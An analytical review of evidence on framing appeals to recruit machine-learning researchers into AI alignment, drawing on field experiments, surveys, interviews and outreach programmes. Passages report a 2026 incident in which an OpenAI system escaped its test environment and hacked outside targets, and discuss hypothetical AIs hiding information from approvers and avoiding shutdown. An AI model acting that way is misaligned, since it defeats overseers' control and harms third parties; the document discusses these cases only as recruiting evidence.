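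Health also improved. The number of women giving birth at health centres rose by 30% relative to the service districts, and the share of young children who were underweight was about five percentage points below the service districts' 21%. This reduction of a quarter is the study's most striking result but also one of its less certain ones. Its p-values range from about 0.06 to 0.11 depending on the method, and the evidence for the extra visits is stronger.

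The service recruits may have done less because they were disappointed to learn during training that the job was also a career. Crowding out would then explain part of the gap. Ashraf and colleagues think this unlikely to explain much, because the gap in visits was about the same in each six-month period and the service recruits were no more likely to leave (around 18% of each group had stopped reporting visits by the end). But they concede that lasting discouragement could have contributed if it didn't lead people to quit.

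Exam scores and the other traits the researchers measured accounted for only 44% of the gap in visits. The career poster seems to have attracted people who were better at the job in ways an application form wouldn't show. A recruiter who keeps the old advertisement and raises the entry requirements therefore may not get the same result.

The poster's long-run results on promotion are weaker. By 2019, only five of the original 307 health workers had applied for the training that leads to a higher post, and three had been accepted. Ambitious people evidently joined for the chance of promotion, but few of them advanced. The opportunities existed, so the poster wasn't dishonest, but an advertisement can succeed on every measure of performance even when most of its readers never get what it promised.

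### Pay, and surprises about pay

Ashraf and colleagues compare their results with two other studies of how pay affects who applies. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) found that higher salaries for civil-service jobs attracted better-qualified candidates who were just as prosocial. This agrees with the Zambian result for those hired. Deserranno (2019) found that when people expected higher earnings from a job with a non-governmental organisation, prosocial candidates were less likely to apply.

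Deserranno's result supports the fear that money drives away people who care. One possible reason for the difference is that the job combined health promotion with sales. Applicants who heard that it paid well may have concluded that it was mainly a sales job, much as workers in Bénabou and Tirole's 2003 model treat generous pay as information about the task. If so, money is more likely to put off committed people when a job's purpose is ambiguous. The purpose of a safety post is more ambiguous at an AI company that also sells AI systems than at a non-profit research group.

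Deserranno also found that workers disappointed by their earnings were 14 percentage points more likely to drop out over two years. That is a reason to be careful with the career framing in AI safety, because a recruiter who exaggerates the prospects may get more people to switch but lose them later.

### A contrary result from Germany

*Motivational signals in public sector job advertisements* suggests the opposite. It combines an analysis of the wording of German public-sector advertisements with survey answers from 1,863 recruiters. Advertisements that appealed to the desire to help others were associated with better applications and more qualified hires. Appeals to external rewards or to the interest of the work had no statistically significant relationship with either outcome.

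This is some evidence for the duty framing, and it concerns the quality of applicants, on which the police trials provided little evidence. But nobody assigned the advertisements at random. Employers that write about helping others may also offer more attractive jobs or have better recruiters, and would then get better applicants however they worded their advertisements. The Zambian experiment is stronger evidence about the effect of wording because it rules out such explanations. The German finding is still some evidence against a general rule that appeals to service repel good people.

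### From health workers to machine-learning researchers

Applying to be a police officer is a small commitment compared with changing research direction. An applicant spends some time on a form and can withdraw at any point. A message that triples the number of applicants might not persuade any of them to give up a supervisor or a salary.

The value of a career also depends on what else is available. About 70% of the Zambian applicants were farmers, and just over half of the people qualified to apply were either out of work or in unpaid work. Government jobs were scarce, so the chance to start a civil-service career was rare. Established machine-learning researchers already have careers, so the Zambian result is more relevant to students and recent graduates who are struggling to find a first research post.

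Ashraf and colleagues name three conditions under which they would expect a similar result elsewhere: everyone knows that the job has social value, selectors can identify the most able applicants, and other jobs reward ability more than this one does. The second condition is fairly realistic in machine learning, where selectors can look at papers and code. The first is doubtful, because many researchers dispute that alignment work reduces any serious danger. A researcher who doubts that it does may apply for the career without caring about the purpose.

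The third condition probably holds at a non-profit that pays everyone modestly, because a brilliant researcher has to give up a lot to join. It is less likely to hold in a safety team at a leading AI company, where pay and status may match those in the rest of the firm. Able people could then apply whether or not they care about safety, so choosing the most able applicants would no longer mean choosing the most committed. A career appeal should therefore be safer for non-profits than for leading AI companies, even though non-profits are less able to offer well-paid careers.

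Another difference is that the Zambian government decided what its health workers would do, whereas researchers often choose their own problems. A health worker who cared mostly about promotion still had to visit households, and each visit was useful whatever the motive. An ambitious researcher could be more productive by every visible measure and still spend the time on work relabelled as alignment. None of these experiments tested for this, because police departments and health services rarely let new staff decide what their job is.

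## Tests of readings and messages about AI risk

In the police and Zambian experiments, researchers recorded who applied, but the jobs had nothing to do with AI. The people who tested material about AI measured what readers liked, believed or said they would do, but did not record whether readers took up alignment research.

### Which readings researchers liked

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) had about 28 machine-learning researchers read eight introductions to AI safety. They chose the researchers at random from people with papers at three of the field's main conferences in 2021 (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). The researchers rated each reading from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

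*More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, came first overall. Gates's own talk on what AI researchers think about the risks, which drew on about 100 interviews, came second. Sam Bowman's appeal to fellow language-processing researchers was third, followed by John Schulman's discussion of common arguments about alignment and an essay by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. The bottom three were Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research, Ajeya Cotra's explanation of how deep learning could produce misaligned systems, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI.

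The table gives the order on each question. Readings with the same number in a column scored about the same.

| Reading | Session in which people read it | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Steinhardt | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bowman | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Schulman | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Russell | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Christiano | 5 | 4 | – | 4 |
| Cotra | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
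| Carlsmith | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Gates and Burns concluded that the researchers preferred technical material written by and for people in machine learning. In written comments, participants said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and that they disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk or fear. Gates and Burns added that the bottom three readings are popular among effective altruists, which suggests that people who already worry about AI are poor judges of what will appeal to those who don't.

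The ranking seems to favor the research-problem framing over the duty framing, but two of the readings don't fit that pattern. Christiano's overview of research directions is probably the closest of the eight to a pure research pitch, and it came sixth. Gates's talk came second, although it is about alignment and existential risk and Gates is not an AI researcher. Perhaps researchers enjoyed hearing their peers' views, including their objections. None of the eight readings was a career pitch, so the ranking doesn't test that framing.

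The gaps between readings ranked next to each other may be due to chance. Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, and one commenter calculated that a gap at least that large would occur about 29% of the time if the two were equally well liked. That calculation treats the ratings as coming from two separate groups, but the same people rated both readings, so a paired test might have been more sensitive. The gap between Steinhardt and Carlsmith is harder to attribute to chance because it appeared on all three questions.

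Everyone also read the material in the same order, over about three and a half hours. Carlsmith's talk came right after Steinhardt's posts and may have seemed worse by comparison. A reader annoyed by Carlsmith may then have been less patient with Cotra.

A more serious problem is that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment. They contrast an engineering approach to future AI, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a philosophical approach, which uses thought experiments about very advanced systems. A researcher could like the posts and fully agree with them but still have no reason to change field. One commenter observed that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won.

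Participants could see who had written each reading, so the authors' reputations may have mattered too. Another commenter suspected that researchers call an argument deep when it comes from someone they respect and speculative when it comes from a stranger. The commenter proposed swapping the names on the readings, but Gates thought they probably lacked the money and the access to researchers. The readings therefore differed in content, author reputation and framing at once. Gates and Burns also didn't ask whether a reading had changed anyone's mind or track what participants did next.

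### Whether readings changed researchers' minds

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to measure changes of mind. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale before and after reading a short text.

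Respondents who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. On the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

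Field describes these as two distinct worldviews, but the evidence is a set of correlations between answers, and many people held a mixture of the two. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. The 78% is only weak evidence that many researchers could be recruited. Someone can think that researchers in general should be concerned without thinking that they personally should work on the problem, and people already interested in safety may have been more likely to answer the email.

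Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. For example, a system built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes would both do better with more computing power, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. Of those surveyed, 21% knew the idea fairly well or well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. In the abstract, Field incorrectly gives the 21% as the share who had heard of the idea.

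People who knew the idea were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, so Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity and that recruiters should start by explaining the concepts. The evidence is thin. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Familiarity may also result from worry, if worried people read more about safety. The sample included a few safety researchers, probably only seven for these questions, since their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh. They knew the concepts better and were far more worried than everyone else, so they could have produced a good part of the correlation.

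Many people also seem to accept the idea without knowing its name. Just over half of respondents agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, so teaching them the term would not give them a new reason to worry.

The part of Field's survey most relevant to framing is an experiment that randomly gave each person one of four texts: an excerpt from the Russell essay that Gates and Burns used, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Readers found Russell's essay the most convincing of the warnings. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were not statistically significant, and Aschenbrenner's account had much the same effect as the *WIRED* article.

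Field takes this as a sign that experts' worldviews are hard to change. A simpler explanation is that the experiment was too small. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that size, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if their readers ended up roughly a full point apart on the five-point scale, and few five-minute readings have that large an effect.

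Some readers raised the same complaints as in 2022. One wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Others objected to forecasts that just extend a trend line. Researchers whose work depends on evidence could react this way to an appeal to duty, regardless of their views on duty.

### Newcomers and experts at a public talk

A longer event was followed by larger changes, though among a different kind of audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard book talk that lasted about an hour. Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction, and Kestin then raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to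 56.9%.

Most of the changes in estimates came from people newer to the arguments. Nine of the fifteen who had heard only a little about them raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten who called themselves experts on the topic lowered theirs, and none raised them.

This fits the idea that the police service message failed because everybody had already heard it. But the study had no control group, and people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some may have given the answer the speaker seemed to want, although the survey was anonymous. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers.

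### Fear, hope and jobs

Tests on the general public are larger and some are better controlled, but their results appear to conflict on whether to mention extinction. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining how AI could cause a catastrophe. One version dwelt on the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was the control.

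The fear article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found that article less credible, which offset some of its effect. All three articles increased support for regulating AI. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. The fear article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. The fear and hope articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the risks.

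Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, got a much worse result for existential risk. They wrote eighteen short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them, four at a time, to 1,063 Americans. People picked the messages that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk ranked last, behind those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

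Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the tests measured. Roniger tested whether people who had read an article saw more danger than people who hadn't. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to choose between messages, so some theme had to come last even if every message was persuasive. A warning about extinction can make people more worried and still be chosen less often than a message about their jobs.

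A message may also do well in a contest because people already care about its subject, which leaves it little room to change their minds. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a randomised survey in which respondents read that AI capable of replacing many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or saw no date. Even the early dates did little to make people worry about their own jobs. This suggests that the most popular theme isn't necessarily the most persuasive, although the experiment tested only the effect of dates, not of messages about jobs in general.

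Neither test on extinction fully tests the duty framing, which also depends on readers believing that the work would help and that they are needed. The fear article addressed only the danger. Roniger attributes the hopeful article's success with regulation partly to readers' belief that regulation would work, which suggests that a duty appeal should explain what alignment research can achieve. The evidence is weak because the study used only one article for each emotion, and other differences between the articles could explain the results. Roniger said in a later comment that it was hard to make solid recommendations from the study alone.

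Some recruiters may avoid mentioning extinction for fear of seeming to dismiss the harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, showed more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States headlines about either catastrophic or present-day AI risks. Headlines about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this as evidence about individuals, but points out that talk of extinction could still affect which research gets funded.

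### Real incidents

Concrete examples seem to help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which every story about AI harm raised concern, but stories about identifiable victims raised it more than statistics did. An appeal based on extinction can't use this technique directly because nobody has yet died in such a catastrophe.

Describing a real incident may persuade people more than citing warnings does. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans responded to scripts about AI risk in the summer of 2026. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script described how OpenAI's system had escaped its test environment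 and hacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. Participants who heard it no longer dismissed future catastrophes as scaremongering.

Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time and didn't assign people to versions at random, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. Machine-learning researchers are also more likely to have heard about it already, whereas most of the focus-group members had not. Still, an incident like this addresses the two complaints that researchers made most clearly in 2022, about speculation and lack of evidence. It also gives a recruiter a technical problem to describe, which is why the system did it and how to prevent similar incidents. That makes it useful for both the puzzle framing and the duty framing.

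### Averages can mislead recruiters

A research field needs a small number of capable people, unlike a political campaign, which needs to persuade many, so a text's average rating may not show how well it recruits researchers. Suppose 100 researchers read two texts. All of them give the first a 5, and none changes field. Ninety-five give the second a 2 and five give it a 7. The second text averages only 2.25, but one of the five who gave it a 7 changes field.

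Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction is a poor theme for the public, but they note that warnings of mortal danger moved members of the AI safety community, including themselves, to act. They conclude that such people are unusual. If a recruiter is looking for unusual people, the theme's low average score matters less. It matters more whether the theme drives away good researchers whom another message would have attracted, and the recruiter can't tell that from an average either.

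### The experiment nobody has run

In a direct test, experimenters would send machine-learning researchers the same description of an alignment problem, from the same sender, and vary only the reason given for working on it. One version would present the problem as technically interesting, another would explain what could happen if nobody solves it, and a third would describe the jobs and publications the work could lead to. All three would end with the same invitation, for example to apply for a funded research visit. To measure the effect of reputation, the experimenters could also randomize the sender's name, with the permission of the people concerned.

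People who work together may compare messages, so it would be better to assign framings to whole research groups than to individuals. Everyone who accepts the invitation should then get the same information about the risks, the research and the career prospects, just as the Zambian recruits all got the same information about promotion. That way, later differences between people recruited with different framings would mostly reflect who each framing attracted.

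The main obstacle to testing messages is the number of researchers required. If 1% of those who got one message applied and 2% of those who got another did, an experiment would need about 2,300 people per message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 7,000 for three messages. Changes of field are much rarer than applications, and an experiment would need nearly 12,000 people per message to distinguish a rate of 0.2% from one of 0.4%. Assigning messages to whole research groups instead of individuals would increase all of these numbers.

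Recruiters could instead test the framings on people who have already signed up for a safety course. If 10% of one group and 15% of another later changed field, about 700 people per message would be enough to detect the difference. But framing might matter less to people who are already interested, as the Fort Worth police emails suggested. The test would also miss anyone a poor first message had put off.

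Following people for a year would be easier in machine learning than in most professions, because papers, code and job changes are often public. Experimenters could use these records to track even researchers who never replied. Field heard from only about a tenth of the people emailed, and a follow-up questionnaire would probably also get few replies. Reviewers who didn't know which message each researcher had received could judge whether that researcher's new work was relevant to alignment or just relabelled. A year is long enough for a new project or a first paper but too short to tell who stays in alignment, so the experimenters should check the same records again after three years.

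## Conversations with machine-learning researchers and what followed

A recruiter who talks with a researcher can answer objections, find out what the researcher works on and ask months later what they did. Vael Gates, Marius Hobbhahn and the non-profit Arkose each talked about AI risk with roughly a hundred or more researchers and reported what happened next. None randomly assigned people to different framings, so their reports are better evidence of what researchers say they need than of which appeal works best.

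### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022, Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates randomly selected 92 of them from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. Gates's talk in the reading test drew on these interviews.

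The people who agreed to talk were less random. Gates's cold emails offered payment and asked about the benefits and risks of AI, but did not mention AI safety. Leaving safety out was sensible, because it stopped the sample from filling up with people who already cared about it. But Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% replied, and thought this favoured friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to help, talk about their work or earn the money. Gates ran eleven of the interviews separately and paid more for them. Five of those were with hand-picked, mostly senior researchers who Gates thought would not have taken part without the money.

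Most interviewees were early in their careers. Thirty-eight were PhD students and only three were full professors.

Gates asked when, if ever, AI would be able to do all current human jobs, and presented two arguments about an imaginary AI chief executive. The first was about the alignment problem. The owners might tell the AI to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects, but nobody knows how to turn all of those wishes into a mathematical objective. A highly intelligent system might therefore pursue something its designers did not intend, which could be dangerous.

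The second argument relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. For example, if people approve an AI's plans from a one-page memo, the AI could better achieve its goal by leaving out whatever would make them refuse. The argument applies even if nobody gave the AI a survival instinct.

Researchers disagreed about both arguments. Of the 95 who responded to the first, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both. Of the 91 who responded to the second, 55 called it valid at some point. The analysis counts everyone who ever said "valid" as accepting the argument, so it probably overstates how many were persuaded.

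Some of the sceptics expected developers to solve alignment problems in the normal course of their work, or to catch them in testing before release. Others said people have alignment problems too, and thought this limited how bad the problem could be for AI. Seventeen interviewees were more worried about people misusing AI.

### Who said they would work on it

Gates asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. *Interviews* reports that 13 of the 55 with a recorded answer were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more about the problem first, or wanted a more specific research question or incentives to work on it.

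Some of the people who declined said they had other priorities, interests or skills and felt the problem was not theirs to address. Some said they would have needed to see examples of the risks in existing systems. Others thought they were too far from the forefront of such research to be a good fit.

A request for a specific question fits the puzzle framing, and a request for incentives fits the career framing. The people who said the problem wasn't theirs were, in effect, rejecting the last step of the duty framing. Many researchers assumed companies, governments or society already had the problem under control or soon would. Evidence about how few people work on the problem might change that assumption, but more evidence of danger wouldn't.

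Agreement with the arguments was also a poor predictor of interest in the work. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 24% of those who accepted the alignment argument were potentially interested, compared with 31% of those who did not. Whether people expected advanced AI at all did seem to matter, since none of those who thought it would never arrive expressed interest.

These comparisons are unreliable because Gates chose whom to ask. Gates tended not to ask people who rejected the arguments or thought advanced AI would never arrive, to avoid frustrating them, and the sceptics Gates did ask were probably more open than most. Gates also asked the question more often in later interviews. The 13 interested people make up 24% of those with a recorded answer but 13% of everyone interviewed, and the true share is probably between the two.

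### What they did afterwards

In late July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action in their work.

None of the 12 had said that they were interested in alignment research.

| Answer about working on alignment | Replied to the follow-up | Reported a new action |
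|---|---:|---:|
| No | 28 | 7 |
| Potentially interested | 11 | 0 |
| Already working on it | 2 | 0 |
| No answer, or one that fitted no category | 41 | 5 |

A recruiter who had kept in touch only with the interested people would have missed everyone who reported doing something. The results give no reason to treat stated interest as a sign that someone will act. They also don't show that interested people are less likely to act than people who say no. If interest made no difference, there would still be about a one in thirteen chance that all seven new actions in the first two rows came from people who had said no.

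The two questions may have measured different things. When asked about working on alignment, a researcher may think of changing fields, or wonder whether their current job leaves room for a related project. A "new action" could be much smaller, and Gates did not know what most of the actions were. People may also express interest out of politeness, especially at the end of a paid conversation with someone who clearly cares about the subject.

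If a trial of the three framings measured only what people said they would do, it could find that one produced twice as much stated interest as another but provide little evidence about which brings more people into the field.

The figure for lasting effects is also hard to interpret, because Gates didn't ask which way people's beliefs had changed. People who had rejected the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had accepted it. Perhaps they found the discussion interesting and took the worry more seriously afterwards, but some may have become more confident that it was misplaced.

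A recruiter deciding whom to contact again would probably learn more from asking people whether they had changed their minds during the interview than from asking about their interest. Of the 58 people with an answer, 24 said yes, and they were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49). None of those who said no reported a new action. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, so 24 out of 58 is not a fair estimate of the share of people an interview persuades. The correlation may also partly reflect a habit of giving agreeable answers.

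Almost all the people who reported new actions had never heard of AI alignment before the interview. Like the police trials, this is a hint that novelty matters, but 12 people are too few to show it.

### How the analysis could mislead

One person, who had not conducted the interviews, labelled most of the answers. The labelling was not blinded, and Gates did not check all of it. The results also depended heavily on how the analysis classified people's fields. The share of deep learning researchers who rejected the alignment argument was 55% when the analysis used people's own descriptions of their field, but 35% when it used their websites and Google Scholar profiles. Because 83 interviewees agreed to share anonymised transcripts, other researchers could repeat the labelling more carefully.

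The analysis also calculated more than 360 correlations among traits and answers under one way of sorting people by field. About 18 would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck alone, and 17 did. One that would especially interest recruiters is that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (p = 0.002). This could still be true, but the analysis includes a warning against calling such correlations significant. The evidence is too weak to guide recruiters' choice of which universities or subfields to approach.

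### Talking to academics in Tübingen

Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, described much less formal conversations. During his master's and PhD, he talked to between 100 and 200 academics, mostly PhD students. That total includes people he spoke to in group meetings, invited talks and short chats beside a poster headed "AI safety introduction - questions welcome". He reported his impressions and did not count how many people reacted in each way.

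He found that people were less likely to take him seriously when he used existential risk to explain why the problem mattered. Some suspected that he wanted attention. People were more interested when he started from a technical difficulty, such as how hard it is to see why a neural network gives a particular answer, or how people could lose control of a powerful system. This agrees with the comments in Gates and Burns's reading test, and it comes from conversations where people could ask questions.

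The comparison is only between ways of starting a conversation, and extinction could still come up later. One commenter pointed out that Hobbhahn's poster referred to "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than humans. Hobbhahn replied that many of his conversations did reach existential risk, but only after about half an hour on other topics. Another commenter worried that avoiding the topic would leave people confused about what AI safety is. Hobbhahn had already met academics who thought the term meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI.

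Hobbhahn's preferred opening, "uncontrollability", is both a technical problem and a danger, so it presents alignment as more than a puzzle. It may work because it describes a mechanism before a disaster. Hobbhahn thinks people who don't know how AI could lead to extinction will naturally find the claim implausible, just as he is sceptical when someone says that fertiliser will end civilisation without explaining how.

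Experience could account for some of the difference. Hobbhahn said that his conversations went better over the years, and he might have become better at explaining the problem or gained credibility by starting a PhD. If he also used technical openings more often during that time, they would look more effective than they were.

Senior academics tended to dismiss the problem more quickly, though he had talked to only a handful of professors and a few were intrigued. He suggested this was because their status depends on their current field, they had little reason to defer to a student, and they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. In Gates's interviews, by contrast, researchers who accepted both arguments had more widely cited papers on average than those who didn't, and age made little difference. But Gates's interviewees had agreed to a long paid conversation, unlike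 a professor walking past a poster. Neither sample is good evidence of how senior researchers in general would react.

Fear for their careers came up often. PhD students knew that they had to publish and that other academics might not take safety work seriously. They often cared most about being shown how to combine safety research with an academic career. PhD students and postdocs also tended to dismiss blog posts but take papers seriously, even without peer review. Hobbhahn used the career framing to reassure people that they could do safety research without giving up the career they already wanted, whereas a fellowship advertisement uses it to promise them a better one.

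Even so, people who agreed that AI safety was a very big problem, and knew how they could contribute, rarely changed what they did. Many were more interested in relabelling their current topic as safety work, which Hobbhahn admitted he had done himself. He knew of some people who had entered the field because of conversations with him, but gave no number. He stopped trying to convince people to work on safety, and instead explained why some researchers do and suggested ways to start.

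In a later comment reviewing the post, Hobbhahn wrote that people had become much more receptive. More were changing what they did than he had expected, though probably still fewer than one in ten. By then he was talking mostly to lawmakers, journalists and civil society, so his comment is weak evidence about machine-learning researchers.

### Projects close to their present work

Gates and Hobbhahn both came to think that researchers need a project close to what they already do. Gates's interviewees wanted to know what alignment research covers, how it overlaps with their own work and which specific technical problems they could work on with their existing skills. Hobbhahn found that concrete options related to someone's current research were always most helpful.

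He said, for example, that people who work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, could study how to design those rewards, or inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer goals from behaviour. People who make neural networks more capable could work on interpretability, the study of how a trained network produces its outputs. Someone with a narrow specialism in robotics would have to move further from their current work.

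A researcher can find a problem fascinating but too far from their present work. Their skills, code and reputation are worth most near their current topic, and a neighbouring project preserves most of that value. If a PhD student can turn the next chapter of a thesis into a safety project, they don't need a new supervisor or a new source of funding. Presenting alignment as a puzzle is therefore harder than it first appears, because the recruiter has to know both the alignment literature and the other person's field, and can't make the case in a short message.

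If recruiters offer everyone the safety problem closest to their current work, most newcomers will end up on topics that already have plenty of researchers, such as distributional shift, because more people work close to those topics. The closest project is also the easiest to relabel as safety research. A recruiter who wants people to work on neglected problems will often have to ask them to move further from their field, and fewer will do it.

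Small changes in a researcher's work can still be worthwhile. A professor who takes on one student to work on reward design would not appear in a count of people who switched fields, but may produce more relevant research than a beginner who did switch.

### Arkose's calls

Gates later founded Arkose to hold this kind of conversation on a larger scale. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held one-on-one calls with 311 experienced machine-learning professionals. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average and covered AI risks, research related to the person's expertise, and opportunities such as jobs and funding. Only 4% of the professionals had more than one call.

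Arkose used all three framings and adapted them to the person. It said it often emphasised both the potential for positive impact and the "simple legitimacy of the work", meaning that researchers can get it funded and publish it at top conferences. Staff also discussed how safety research overlapped with the person's own, and often talked to professors about open grants. They found that offering career coaching was not always appropriate, especially for academics. As with other mixed appeals, the results can't show which part of the pitch mattered.

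Immediately after the call, 52% of participants gave feedback, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone who had a call. Most of the reported effects were small. When Arkose had 86 responses, it reported that 62% of respondents expected the call to speed up their involvement by up to three months and 14% by three to twelve months. Only three people (3.5%) reported a significant change of trajectory.

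It isn't clear what a few months' acceleration means for someone who might otherwise never have become involved. A professor who would have started safety research in January but starts the previous October has gained three months, but if the professor would never have started, the call can only change whether they join. People also answered right after talking to someone who hoped to help them, when politeness is most likely to affect their answers.

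The later results are more informative but based on much less data. After 223 calls, Arkose had received 12 replies to its six-month follow-up form. Five of the 12 had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done.

Arkose estimates that each call cost around $1,000. If the 12 were typical, a quarter of calls led to new research, at a cost of about $4,000 each time. If nobody else did any new research, the cost was more than $70,000 each time. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because people with something to report are more likely to fill in a form, and some of the 223 calls were probably too recent for a six-month follow-up.

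Getting people onto a call was difficult too. Arkose emailed between 200 and 500 professionals a week, and 2.3% responded. The rate had earlier fallen from 2.9% to 1.7% after Victoria Brook took over from Gates as executive director. Arkose thought the rate fell partly because it had first contacted the people it considered most likely to be interested, and partly because Brook worked in a British time zone while many researchers were in the United States. If the first explanation is right, an early response rate is a poor guide to how many researchers a larger programme could reach.

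Arkose closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money. Several funders had told Arkose that it was close to meeting their standard for funding, but most gave little or no feedback. Arkose guessed that funders might have worried that poor outreach would put off senior researchers. Its closure is therefore weak evidence that the calls didn't work. In its earlier funding request, Arkose had said that changing direction in mid-career might be too much to ask of people who had only just heard about the risks.

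### Since ChatGPT

Gates's interviews and Hobbhahn's original conversations took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Among Gates's interviewees, 22% thought humanity would never develop advanced AI, and of those who thought it would, only about a third expected it within 50 years. These beliefs probably did much to limit interest, and they are harder to hold now that AI systems can do much more. Familiarity with safety arguments seems to have spread less quickly. Arkose judged that 46% of the people it reached by cold email had no prior knowledge of AI safety, but it was looking for newcomers.

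Recruiters can now also give the examples from existing systems that some interviewees asked for. The Hugging Face incident of 2026 illustrates Gates's first argument well, because OpenAI's system did something its developers did not intend. It also weakens the objection that testing will catch problems in time, since the damage happened during a test. It illustrates the second argument less clearly, because a system can break out of a test without resisting shutdown.

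An incident like this doesn't address the other reasons for declining. Someone who thinks the problem is somebody else's responsibility may decide it is OpenAI's. Academics who felt too far from the forefront in 2022 may feel even further from it if the most important examples come from companies whose systems they can't examine.

Nobody seems to have repeated Gates's interviews with a new sample of conference authors. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) compares itself with them, but its 17 interviewees were AI safety experts, so it can't show how researchers outside the field would respond today. A repeat would need to ask everyone the same questions this time and follow up on what they actually did. Gates could also check what the original 97 interviewees have published in the more than four years since, to see whether the 13 who were interested ever worked on alignment and whether the 12 who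 reported new actions kept going.

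## Surveys of researchers' beliefs and reasons for joining

Gates, Hobbhahn and Arkose talked with several hundred researchers in total, all of whom had agreed to talk. Surveys reach thousands, so they give a better idea of how many researchers already hold the beliefs that an appeal to duty relies on. Many of their questions are about whether the danger is real, a few are about whether enough people are working on it, and almost none are about whether the work would succeed or whether the respondent could contribute.

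### How many researchers think the danger is real

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times. It got answers from 352 people in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the newest results, from a survey in December 2024.

On one question, respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives the median answer as 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, which suggests a smaller increase in concern than the doubled median does. People tend to give round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median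 straight from 5% to 10%.

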